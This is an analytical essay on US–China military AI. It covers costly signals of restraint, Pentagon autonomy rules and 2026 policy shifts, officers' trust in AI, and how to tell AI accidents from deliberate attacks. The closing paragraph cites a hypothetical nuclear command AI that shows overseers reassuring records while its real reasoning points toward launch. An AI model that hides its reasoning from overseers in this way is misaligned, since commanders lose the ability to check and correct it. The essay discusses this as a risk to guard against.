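In an assurance game, a government that means to test has to convince its rival. Suppose that Washington's stakes are *a* = 3 and *b* = 8, but Beijing worries that Washington's *a* is 8. If Beijing believes that Washington will test, Beijing will test too. Otherwise, both will rush. An honest Washington gains 10 from being believed, since it scores 0 instead of −10. A dishonest Washington, with *a* = 8, would gain 13 because it could rush while Beijing tested. A dishonest government would therefore accept a larger loss than an honest one in order to be believed.

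This is the central problem in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. That promise concerns how a country uses its lead rather than how carefully it builds weapons, but much of the paper's reasoning also applies to testing.

Private assurances cost nothing, so they are weak evidence that a state will keep its word. Money already spent is only slightly better evidence. Washington could build an expensive test range to impress Beijing and still send untested drones to sea. The yearly cost of running the range has the same weakness, because Washington would pay it whether or not it kept its word.

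A better signal penalizes the government only if it cheats. In this example, a penalty of more than 3 would lead even a dishonest US government to test its weapons. A president could publicly promise to test every autonomous weapon and risk embarrassment by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. A promise about testing may be easier to enforce at home because untested weapons also endanger American troops, so even members of Congress who cared nothing about reassuring China could object.

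Patell and Guest also suggest that a state could put something valuable in another country's hands, which the state would lose if it cheated. For example, the United States might keep AI chips abroad and use them remotely, knowing that the host country could seize or destroy them. They concede that such ideas are far outside normal security policy.

The strongest signal would make cheating impossible. Permissive action links, the locks that keep nuclear weapons from being armed without a code, show that a military can build limits into its own weapons. A similar lock might stop a drone from operating without a valid test certificate. To trust the signal, Beijing would have to be sure that the lock worked, that Washington could not remove it and that Washington had no other drones without one. Inspections thorough enough to confirm these things could also reveal how to defeat the drones.

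Patell and Guest give two reasons why promises may not last. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a state that later becomes far more powerful, and a new leader may not share the intentions of the one who made the promise. The first problem is smaller for promises about testing ordinary weapons than for promises about overwhelming AI power, because a state gains less by cheating. Regular talks can help with the second by giving rivals fresh evidence of a government's aims.

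They recommend combining several modest measures, such as written rules, independent audits and the appointment of officials with a record of restraint. Even these can go wrong. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons to reassure rivals, the rivals might take the change as a hint of new capabilities. But signals can work without removing every doubt. In the assurance game, Beijing would rush if it thought there was an even chance that Washington would test, but evidence that raised its estimate to just over 60% would be enough to change its decision.

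## What the two militaries say and do about AI failure

In the game, a common danger could end a race only if both governments believed in it. American and Chinese officials both say they worry about military AI going wrong. But that could mean a weapon hitting the wrong target, a commander losing control of a battle, a false warning of nuclear attack or a chatbot criticising the Communist Party. If the two governments fear different failures, they may have little to discuss.

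The American side is easier to study because the Pentagon publishes some of the rules for its weapons. The Chinese texts that scholars usually cite are diplomatic papers addressed to other governments. They are better evidence of how Beijing wants other countries to behave than of how the Chinese military tests its drones.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. That phrase is central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons, and Scharre (2023) thought changing it would have been very significant. The word "appropriate" leaves a lot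 of room, since a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to activate a weapon that may then choose its own targets.

US rules require engineers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again after changing the software. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Unless an exemption applies, a new autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive it. At the second review, the officials check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

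Under the directive, a failure can result from a software fault, an operator's mistake, enemy jamming or a situation nobody foresaw. This definition is close to that of an AI accident, but it also includes deception by an enemy. The Pentagon aims to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and says this does not mean minimizing risk by never attacking. Like the states in the game, the Pentagon accepts some chance of an accident in return for a military advantage.

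An attack counts as unintended if it hits people or objects that the commander did not mean to hit, or causes unacceptable harm to bystanders. This definition leaves out the risk that a foreign government might mistake the attack for an act of war, which is the danger that matters most for US–China cooperation.

Some of the exemptions matter for encounters at sea. A ship's defences need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, such as missiles or drones, to stop a sudden or massed attack. Systems that can only jam equipment are also exempt. In the imagined clash between a patrol drone that starts jamming and a warship that fires, both navies could therefore have followed the American rules without any senior official reviewing either system. The exemption for ship defences is understandable because navies have relied on automated defences for decades,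 but the Patriot shootings of 2003 show that familiar systems can fail too.

The directive, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which appears to exclude decision-support systems such as Maven. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If over-reliance on AI did contribute to the Minab school strike, the directive probably did not cover the software involved, although the law of war still applied to the people using it.

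Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the US military fields them as semi-autonomous as a matter of doctrine and policy. A policy change could therefore turn them into autonomous weapons without any change visible to a foreign navy.

### Faster adoption since January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures, which the magazine calls unprecedented, against the company. The dispute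 was partly about whether a model's developer or the military should decide which uses are acceptable.

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a Biden memorandum and reversed several of its oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

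Faster adoption need not weaken testing. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Just Security described the update as a chance to tighten the directive's definitions. The administration could also argue that the Pentagon will test weapons carefully for its own reasons, as Sheehan's parallel action would require, because soldiers have no use for weapons that fail. However, Horowitz and Scharre found that the pressure to cut testing short was strongest just before and during wars, and Trump signed the memorandum little more than three months after the Iran war began.

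A week after Trump signed the rewrite, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, sent Hegseth six questions about it. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also feared that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians, so that the host country would restrict American use of its bases. None of his questions concerned an accidental clash with China. The accidents he described would mostly hurt the United States and its allies, and a rival might want to cause them.

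On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gives the command until 1 October 2027 to reach its first operational capability. Under the memo, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary laws. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and does not mention testing or accidents. A mission statement is weak evidence of how a military will test its weapons, but this one leaves the new commander little doubt that superiors want rapid, large-scale production first.

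### Can officers tell when a machine is wrong?

The faster a military selects targets, the more it depends on its officers to notice a machine's mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in the Iran war information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Before the war, 20 people in one Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000, but a smaller staff also has fewer people to notice errors.

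Patriot crews trusted their machines too much in 2003, but crews can also trust them too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

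In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for both errors. In each of ten rounds, cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed AI system or human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a 2022 survey of nine countries, including China and Russia.

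| | West Point cadets | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer because of it | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of this happening when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share agreeing that AI is more accurate than humans, minus share disagreeing | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |

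The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into an error. The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex, so the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft does not fully explain the gap. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was extensively tested as when it was still undergoing testing, whereas the public treated the two about the same. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may reduce automation bias.

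This kind of caution depends on honest information about testing. If the Pentagon shortened its tests but still described them as extensive, officers like these cadets would probably trust the system more than they should.

Cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues count algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's. Those figures probably overstate the problem. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change the answer.

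The evidence on automation bias has limits too. The cadets' rate rests on only 20 errors, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. They were students taking a 12-minute survey rather than officers in a war. The public answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI chatbots. The experiment also could not show whether cadets would miss a danger that the AI failed to mention, as pilots did in flight simulators. Kahn and colleagues add that even unbiased officers will make mistakes if their procedures call for more trust in a machine than its accuracy warrants.

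In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55, from whom the military will draw its future generals and admirals. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description to measure how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian deaths, the applicable regulations and which other country had adopted it. The officers rated their trust in each version, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

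The number of civilian deaths affected trust most. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest number than at the lowest. It was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for the least precise, and 0.09 lower for full autonomy than for control shared between a person and a machine. Full autonomy reduced trust especially when the technology carried out strikes. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

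Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology had no clear effect on the officers' trust. One officer reasoned that if China used a system, it might also have developed ways to defeat it. Fear of falling behind may therefore lead leaders to buy AI without increasing officers' trust in it. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. American regulation raised it almost as much, so the result only modestly supports shared rules. The officers seem to have wanted oversight regardless of who provided it, and Lushenko did not ask whether they wanted an agreement with China.

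Lushenko presents his results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, but his scenarios described a technology used in a war, not a program advising a president on whether to start one. The article's main text does not give the number of officers who took part. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis. Neither experiment included Chinese officers, who learn about AI in a different military culture and may trust it more or less than the Americans do.

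### What Chinese officials and scholars fear

China's leaders also want their military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to adopt AI quickly. Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for its faster "intelligentization" and wants it to be world-class by mid-century, according to Qi. AI is central to the newest five-year plan, which calls on China to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", as quoted by Lonergan. Trump has put the same ambition more bluntly, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

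Beijing's diplomatic papers on military AI are much more cautious. The 2021 position paper warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. Chinese officials urge all countries, and major powers in particular, to keep military AI safe, reliable and under human control, and to prevent its unchecked spread. A Chinese white paper on arms control groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as new areas for which countries should make rules together. China also says it does not want an AI arms race, but Qi concedes that neither China nor the United States is willing to appear weak in military AI.

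Qi thinks Chinese policy is close in spirit to American policy and "somewhat more explicitly regulatory". Qi's examples do not support the second claim. The American example is a directive that binds the Pentagon, while the Chinese examples are diplomatic initiatives and position papers, which are not rules for the PLA. The PLA may have strict testing rules that it keeps secret, but an American admiral would learn little from the public papers about how carefully China tests its drones.

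Chinese doubts about the technology itself are more concrete. Qi warns that opaque algorithms and unreliable data could cause people to misjudge a situation, and that a very fast battlefield could escape commanders' control or "seduce" them. Such seduction resembles automation bias, because commanders would still have authority over the machine but might stop exercising that authority.

Zhou Bo's call for confidence-building measures showed that these doubts extend beyond universities. But some Chinese officers also distrust American motives, which may prevent cooperation on unreliable AI.

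China's added concern for regime security, meaning the Communist Party's hold on power, changes what counts as an AI failure. American officials would not usually treat a chatbot that criticised the president as a security problem, but Chinese officials could see one that spread forbidden political views that way. This helps explain why rules on generated content are so prominent in the Chinese policy documents that Guo and Zhang studied. Qi also lists fake audio, video and news among the military risks of AI, because a rival could use them to disrupt public opinion and decision-making.

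The concern extends to weapons because the PLA is the Party's army. If its officers came to rely on a system that their political superiors could not understand or correct, the Party would lose some of its control over the military. Chinese leaders therefore have a domestic reason to want human control, in addition to their fear of war with the United States. The same concern may make them more secretive, because a government that sees a failure as a threat to its authority will be reluctant to describe it to a rival.

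### Where the fears overlap

Both governments fear that a machine might take over a nuclear decision or mislead the people making it. Lonergan considers this a mutual concern, and the two presidents affirmed human control over such decisions in 2024. Even here the overlap is limited, because Qi fears that American software could locate China's missiles. Software that did so would be working as intended, so the Pentagon would have no safety reason to fix it.

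Both sides also fear losing control of their own weapons, including through enemy interference. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to consider how much harm could follow if unauthorised people tampered with a weapon, and Qi warns that cyberattacks and deliberate manipulation could distort the AI that leaders rely on. Mutual suspicion limits this fear's value as a basis for cooperation, because if either side thought someone had tampered with one of its drones, it would probably suspect the other first.

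The two militaries' public positions differ most on speed. Chinese papers stress the dangers of escalation, while American policy since January 2026 has treated slow adoption as a danger in itself. In practice, the difference may be much smaller. Qi writes that each military hopes AI will make its soldiers and weapons faster and more effective than the other's, and China's five-year plan does not call for slowing down.

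Neither government fears autonomy in conventional weapons enough to give it up. The Pentagon allows autonomous weapons after review, and China has sought to ban only a narrow class of them. The American officers in Lushenko's experiment were warier of full autonomy than of shared control, but their preferences do not set policy. Each side gives up little by keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, because neither wants a machine to make that decision. But if a human had to control every shot at an incoming missile, a ship and its crew could be lost.

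Each government also fears something that the other has little reason to fear. Washington worries that accidents with autonomous weapons could turn allies against hosting American forces, which Beijing might welcome. Beijing worries that AI could weaken the Party's rule, which many in Washington would not regret. The two governments would therefore need to agree on what counts as an AI incident before they could usefully report one. Otherwise, American officials might expect to discuss a faulty drone while Chinese officials expect to discuss a chatbot.

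## Telling an accident from a deliberate act

If Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as an AI incident, they would still have to recognise one when it happened. A government that mistakes its rival's accident for an attack will respond as if it had been attacked, even if both sides wanted to avoid accidents.

### Why an accident may not look like one

A navy that loses a ship can usually work out what hit it, and often who fired, but it is harder to tell why. Melanie Sisson, writing alongside Xiao for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, lists the ways a crisis involving military AI could begin, though the other government would see only what the system did. The system might make an error that engineers can identify or one they cannot, or it might receive signals distorted by natural causes. Its owner might also use it to disrupt or destroy something, either on purpose or because someone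 acted by mistake or without authority.

Most of the evidence about what caused an incident is in the classified records of the government that owns the system, and that government can choose which records to release. A government that attacked deliberately can therefore claim a malfunction, which makes it hard for a government whose system did malfunction to prove that it did.

The owner may not know the cause either. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* recounts that Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error in the software, which made the system track incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a break. Engineers with the code could explain that fault completely. When a neural network mistakes a ferry for a warship, engineers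 can often repeat the error by feeding it the same images, but they may be unable to explain it. An honest government might then have to tell its rival that it does not know why its drone fired, and a dishonest government could make the same claim.

A third party might also be responsible. Johnson describes a hacker who attacks a state's nuclear command and control while posing as someone else, leading the victim to expect a first strike from its main rival, which may have done nothing. This is known as catalytic escalation. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that AI could make attacks harder to trace, through sophisticated cyberattacks or disinformation about who was responsible. They worry that attackers will no longer expect to get caught. The same uncertainty would hurt an innocent government that could not prove someone had hacked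 its drone.

When evidence is missing, people rely on what they already believe about the other side. Three incidents that predate current military AI show how much this can matter.

### Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs landed where the crew had aimed them, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people.

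The United States said it had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 by mistake, having meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. The CIA had proposed the target, and an officer had estimated its position from its street address, using maps that did not show the embassy's current site. The databases meant for catching such mistakes still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer questioned the target's location before the strike, but nobody stopped it.

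Few people in China believed that the world's most advanced military had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of bad maps. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and Beijing suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. President Clinton apologised, and in June an American envoy took a detailed explanation to Beijing, which the Chinese government called unconvincing. The United States later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the embassy building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American property. The CIA dismissed one officer in 2000. Relations recovered, but the two governments never agreed on what had happened. On the 25th anniversary, Xi Jinping wrote in a Serbian newspaper that NATO had "flagrantly" bombed the embassy.

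An AI system might have found the error by comparing the target with phone directories, recent satellite images and lists of diplomats, but if it had relied on the same databases, it would have repeated the error, perhaps with a high confidence score. Press accounts also attribute the Minab school strike to outdated intelligence, so faster software has not removed the problem.

Blaming a machine would probably not have made the American explanation more believable. China doubted the explanation because it thought highly of American technology, and Johnson found in 2021 that Chinese analysts tended to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate projections. Someone who thinks a rival's weapons are nearly perfect has little reason to believe that one of them failed. By this reasoning, American boasts about dominance in AI make it harder to convince China that a future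 American accident was unintended.

### Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3, a slow propeller-driven surveillance plane, was flying about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan when a Chinese J-8 fighter came to intercept it and the two aircraft collided. The fighter pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the 24 Americans on the EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield without permission.

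China said that the American plane had suddenly turned into the fighter. The United States said that its plane had been flying straight on autopilot and that Chinese pilots had been making dangerously close approaches for months. Neither government accused the other of planning the collision, but each blamed the other for it, and China held the crew for 11 days.

The crisis ended with a letter in which the American ambassador said the United States was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for landing without clearance. Washington insisted that this was not an apology for the flight, but Beijing presented it to the Chinese public as one. China returned the plane in pieces that July. The letter worked because it left open what had happened. A full technical account would have forced at least one government to admit it was wrong.

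If both aircraft had been drones, nobody would have died and China would have had no crew to detain. But the American version of events would have been weaker. The EP-3's autopilot was useful evidence because everyone knew it could do little except hold a course. A machine-learning pilot that could dodge, block or chase another aircraft could have turned for several reasons. Recorders on the two drones might have shown which one turned first, but not whether the other had been flying too close.

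### Mian Channu, 2022

On 9 March 2022 a supersonic Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres from the border. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force had tracked it, and the military announced the intrusion the next day. India said nothing in public until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and expressed regret.

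Pakistan called India's explanation of a technical fault simplistic and demanded a joint investigation, which did not take place. Its prime minister, Imran Khan, said Pakistan could have responded but had shown restraint. In August India dismissed three air force officers, saying they had not followed standard procedures. India had changed its explanation from a technical fault to human error in five months, and no outsider had examined the evidence for either.

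Pakistani officials complained more about Indian negligence than Indian aggression, for reasons that did not depend on trusting India. India had fired only one missile, which carried no warhead and was not aimed at anything important, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Petrov reasoned in much the same way in 1983, when he doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles. Luck also played a part, because the missile could have hit an airliner or arrived during the fighting of February 2019.

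Better automation on the Indian side might have prevented the launch, since a simple lock can stop a missile from firing during maintenance, but automation on the Pakistani side could have been dangerous. The missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace. A program that classified it as an Indian cruise missile would have been correct, but if the program returned fire on that basis, it would have done so without checking whether a single unarmed missile made sense as an attack.

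### Crises with autonomous weapons

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes five imagined crises based on real ones. In the first, a Turkish jet carrying several politicians is flying in Turkey's airspace when a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shoots it down. Russia says it does not know why the battery fired but suspects a fault in the automatic targeting system. Nobody can check whether there was a fault. Turkey asks its NATO allies for military action, and the United States, which does not want a war with Russia, can cite the possible malfunction as a reason to propose inspections instead. Leys writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." He accepts that leaders might still hold Russia responsible and retaliate to protect their credibility.

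In another scenario, a Chinese drone harasses an American F-35 fighter that is flying with four armed drones over the South China Sea. One of the American drones calculates that the fighter is in danger and rams the Chinese drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more patrols. Leys thinks that both governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. He points to the muted American reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone in December 2016, compared with the outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016. But leaders may order more patrols when no pilots are at risk, so he expects such crises to become more frequent but less dangerous.

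His most worrying scenario begins when an American drone mistakes a Chinese radar for a threat and fires first. Both machines and their records are destroyed, so nobody can find out why the drone fired. In the war that follows, each side wrecks the other's satellites. A ceasefire begins two weeks later, but an American robot submarine that has lost contact with its commanders sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials admit they cannot recall the submarines, and China walks out of the negotiations.

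The Chinese negotiators in this story might well believe the sinking was an accident, but they leave because the United States cannot promise it will not happen again. A victim therefore needs more than proof that nobody ordered an attack. The Indian case was easier because India could stop its maintenance work and keep its other missiles on the ground.

Leys also imagines robotic sentries replacing American troops in South Korea. Losing robots would matter less than losing soldiers, so Seoul might doubt that Washington would fight after an attack on them. Washington could reassure Seoul by programming the robots to attack automatically if enough North Korean soldiers crossed the border, but a glitch or a large exercise might then start a war. His remaining scenario, on humanitarian intervention, deals mainly with the political drawbacks of using force.

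Leys describes possibilities without measuring how likely they are. In his scenarios, uncertainty about a machine gives leaders an excuse to step back if they already want one, as the Americans do in the Turkish case, but a reason to fight if they already suspect the other side.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite a 2023 discussion in which the researcher Chris Meserole said it would be exceedingly difficult to calm tensions if one country mistook another's AI accident for aggression. He thought diplomatic channels were essential because they can produce cooperation even when trust is low. Fujimoto and Benz say that governments traditionally resolve misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation. AI models fail in unpredictable ways, so a model's owner may be unable to explain a failure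 convincingly or guarantee that it will not recur.

The historical cases only partly support this. China and the United States never agreed on an explanation for Belgrade or Hainan, but both crises ended. A believable guarantee may matter more, and an agreed explanation less, than Fujimoto and Benz suggest.

Meserole's earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018), suggests another reason why people might misread accidents. He argues that nobody knows how militaries will use AI or how powerful it will become, and that strategists fear a surprise like Germany's blitzkrieg. An officer who expects surprising tactics from a rival's AI may mistake a malfunctioning drone swarm for a deliberate tactic. Meserole wants militaries to demonstrate new tactics openly, as China's navy did when it tested more than 50 drones together. This would give other navies some idea of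 what normal behaviour looks like.

Inadvertent escalation, Johnson's main concern, creates a different problem of proof. If American forces deliberately destroyed a Chinese command centre that controlled both conventional and nuclear missiles, nothing would have malfunctioned. The United States would have to persuade China that it had wanted to stop only the conventional missiles, and no weapon's records could prove that. Johnson also warns that the categories overlap. A leader who orders a nuclear launch because of a false alarm acts deliberately but in error.

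Johnson adds that the public may reach a conclusion before investigators start work. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in 2019, false stories and doctored images spread on social media during an Indian election campaign and encouraged calls for retaliation against Pakistan. AI makes such material easier to produce. A state or group that wanted a war between two others could use such material to make a real accident look deliberate.

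### Do people forgive accidents?

The ideal experiment would describe the same attack to different groups, telling one that it was deliberate, another that a person had made a mistake and a third that a machine had malfunctioned, and then measure how many people in each group wanted to retaliate. Few studies have done this, particularly with officials, and most related studies examine a slightly different question.

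Chu, Holmes and Traven (2020), in *Inferring Intentions from Consequences*, ran two survey experiments about civilian deaths and the destruction of heritage sites in war. People were more likely to think an otherwise identical action was intentional if its consequences were bad. The research builds on an experiment in which the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approved a profitable programme and said he did not care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally.

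These experiments suggest that the victims of a deadly accident start out inclined to see an intention behind it. This fits the difference between Belgrade, where three people died, and Mian Channu, where nobody did, although the two cases also differed in many other ways. The experiments tested side effects that a commander foresaw, so they do not show that people would call an unforeseen software fault deliberate.

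Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong experimental evidence that threats and attacks can make people more determined to resist, and suggestive evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation explain why. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined two survey experiments on China with evidence from real events and found that leaders who complain about foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A leader who has called an accident an attack will therefore find it politically hard to accept a later explanation, however good it is.

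Research on machines has focused on blame. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans, partly to test how a weapon's autonomy affects how much people blame its operators for mistakes that kill civilians. The respondents were judging their own side, so their answers are a poor guide to how they would treat an enemy that made the same mistake.

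Kenneth Payne of King's College London addressed the problem more directly by simulating a crisis between AI models. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more escalatory one. That player knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Payne wanted to find out whether the models could explain accidents and recognise them. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online commentary on the simulation, accidents led to strategic nuclear war twice as often as the models' own decisions did. That ratio depends on how often the simulation introduced accidents and how severe they were. It is also weak evidence of how presidents would act, because they have more at stake than a language model. Running the same simulation with human officers would be much more useful.

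### The cost of accepting an excuse

Suppose a navy has ten incidents a year involving a rival's drones. Nine are accidents and one is a deliberate test of the navy's defences, but the rival always claims a malfunction. If the navy accepts every claim, it is right nine times out of ten. But the rival then learns that it can test the navy's defences without consequences, and does so nine times a year instead of once. The navy now faces 18 incidents a year, and only half of the rival's claims are true.

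If the navy retaliates after every incident, the rival has less reason to probe than it would under a tolerant policy, but the navy will also retaliate for the nine accidents. The rival, knowing that it did nothing deliberate, may see this as unprovoked aggression and retaliate in turn, so this policy makes accidents more dangerous.

AI makes this dilemma worse because it is widely known to fail, so a claim that a neural network fired by mistake is easier to believe than a claim that a trained pilot did. Governments that emphasize accident risk add to the problem, because their warnings that military AI is unreliable make the excuse more believable. A government might even test a system poorly, or keep few records of its actions, so that the government could later deny responsibility.

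A state that falsely blames an attack on a malfunction has to tell its allies, its own troops and its enemies that its weapon does not work. It may also have to withdraw the weapon to make the story believable, and if it reports the same fault repeatedly, it will look either dishonest or incompetent. These drawbacks limit how often a state can use the excuse, but they do little to prevent a single important attack disguised as an accident.

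The victim can reduce the problem by responding to the harm, without having to prove intention. Suppose a probe is worth 3 to the rival, in invented units like those in the earlier game, and a drone's owner faces a penalty of 4 for any incident, whether accidental or deliberate. The penalty might be compensation, or a promise to keep that type of drone out of the area until engineers have fixed it. The rival then loses more from a probe than it gains, and an honest government has a stronger reason to test its drones. The method works only for minor incidents, because a surprise attack on a fleet could be worth far more than any penalty, and only if the rival accepts the penalty without treating it as an attack.

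### Evidence that a rival might believe

Some useful evidence has to exist before an incident. Markings or radio signals could show that an aircraft carries no crew, or that software is flying it, so that the other side would not assume a pilot had chosen each turn. But an enemy could also use them to identify aircraft it could ram or seize without killing anyone. Markings also depend on the honesty of the side using them. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, points out in his reply to Sisson that an observer can hardly tell a drone with AI software from one without it.

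Kahl also suggests that the two militaries promise to require a person's approval for any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters. This promise would help with proof as well as safety, because a government whose drone opened fire could not blame the machine without admitting that it had broken its word or that its safeguards had failed. He also proposes that the two governments define terms such as "accidental/unauthorized disruption of function" in advance.

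The owner's most useful step in the first hours is to admit that something has gone wrong. The admission should reach the other government before its leaders have publicly called the incident an attack, since the experiments on China suggest that backing down afterwards would hurt them politically. India missed that chance in 2022, when Pakistan announced the missile's arrival first. The owner should say only what it knows, because an early explanation that turns out to be wrong, as India's apparently did, can look like a lie. Kahl also warns that someone could use AI to fake a message from the other government, and he wants the two governments to agree on ways to verify the text and voices on official channels.

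The next source of evidence would be records from the machine itself. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, has suggested a "black box" that would show why an autonomous weapon acted as it did. Sun, in the same exchange as Sisson and Kahl, wants militaries to log errors by type and to report cases in which a system's decisions differ sharply from what its designers expected. He also thinks crisis channels need technical means of telling a failure from a hostile act. If China already had a list of a US drone's known faults, it would have more reason to believe a US claim that one of them had caused an accident, but Chinese engineers could also learn from the list how to cause an accident.

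Hashing offers a partial way around the secrecy. A computer can turn a log into a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the log but reveals nothing useful about its contents. The Pentagon could send Beijing a new hash every hour. After an incident, it would release only the relevant log, and Chinese experts could check that it matched the hash they already had. This would rule out most later editing, but it would not prove that the drone had recorded events accurately or that the log came from the right drone.

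Investigators could then run the same software on the same recorded data to see whether it made the same mistake. If it did, they would know that the drone could have fired without an order, but not whether someone had trained it to make that mistake or a hacker had doctored its sensor data. Explanations written by the AI would be even weaker evidence. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that displays reassuring records while its real reasoning points towards a launch.

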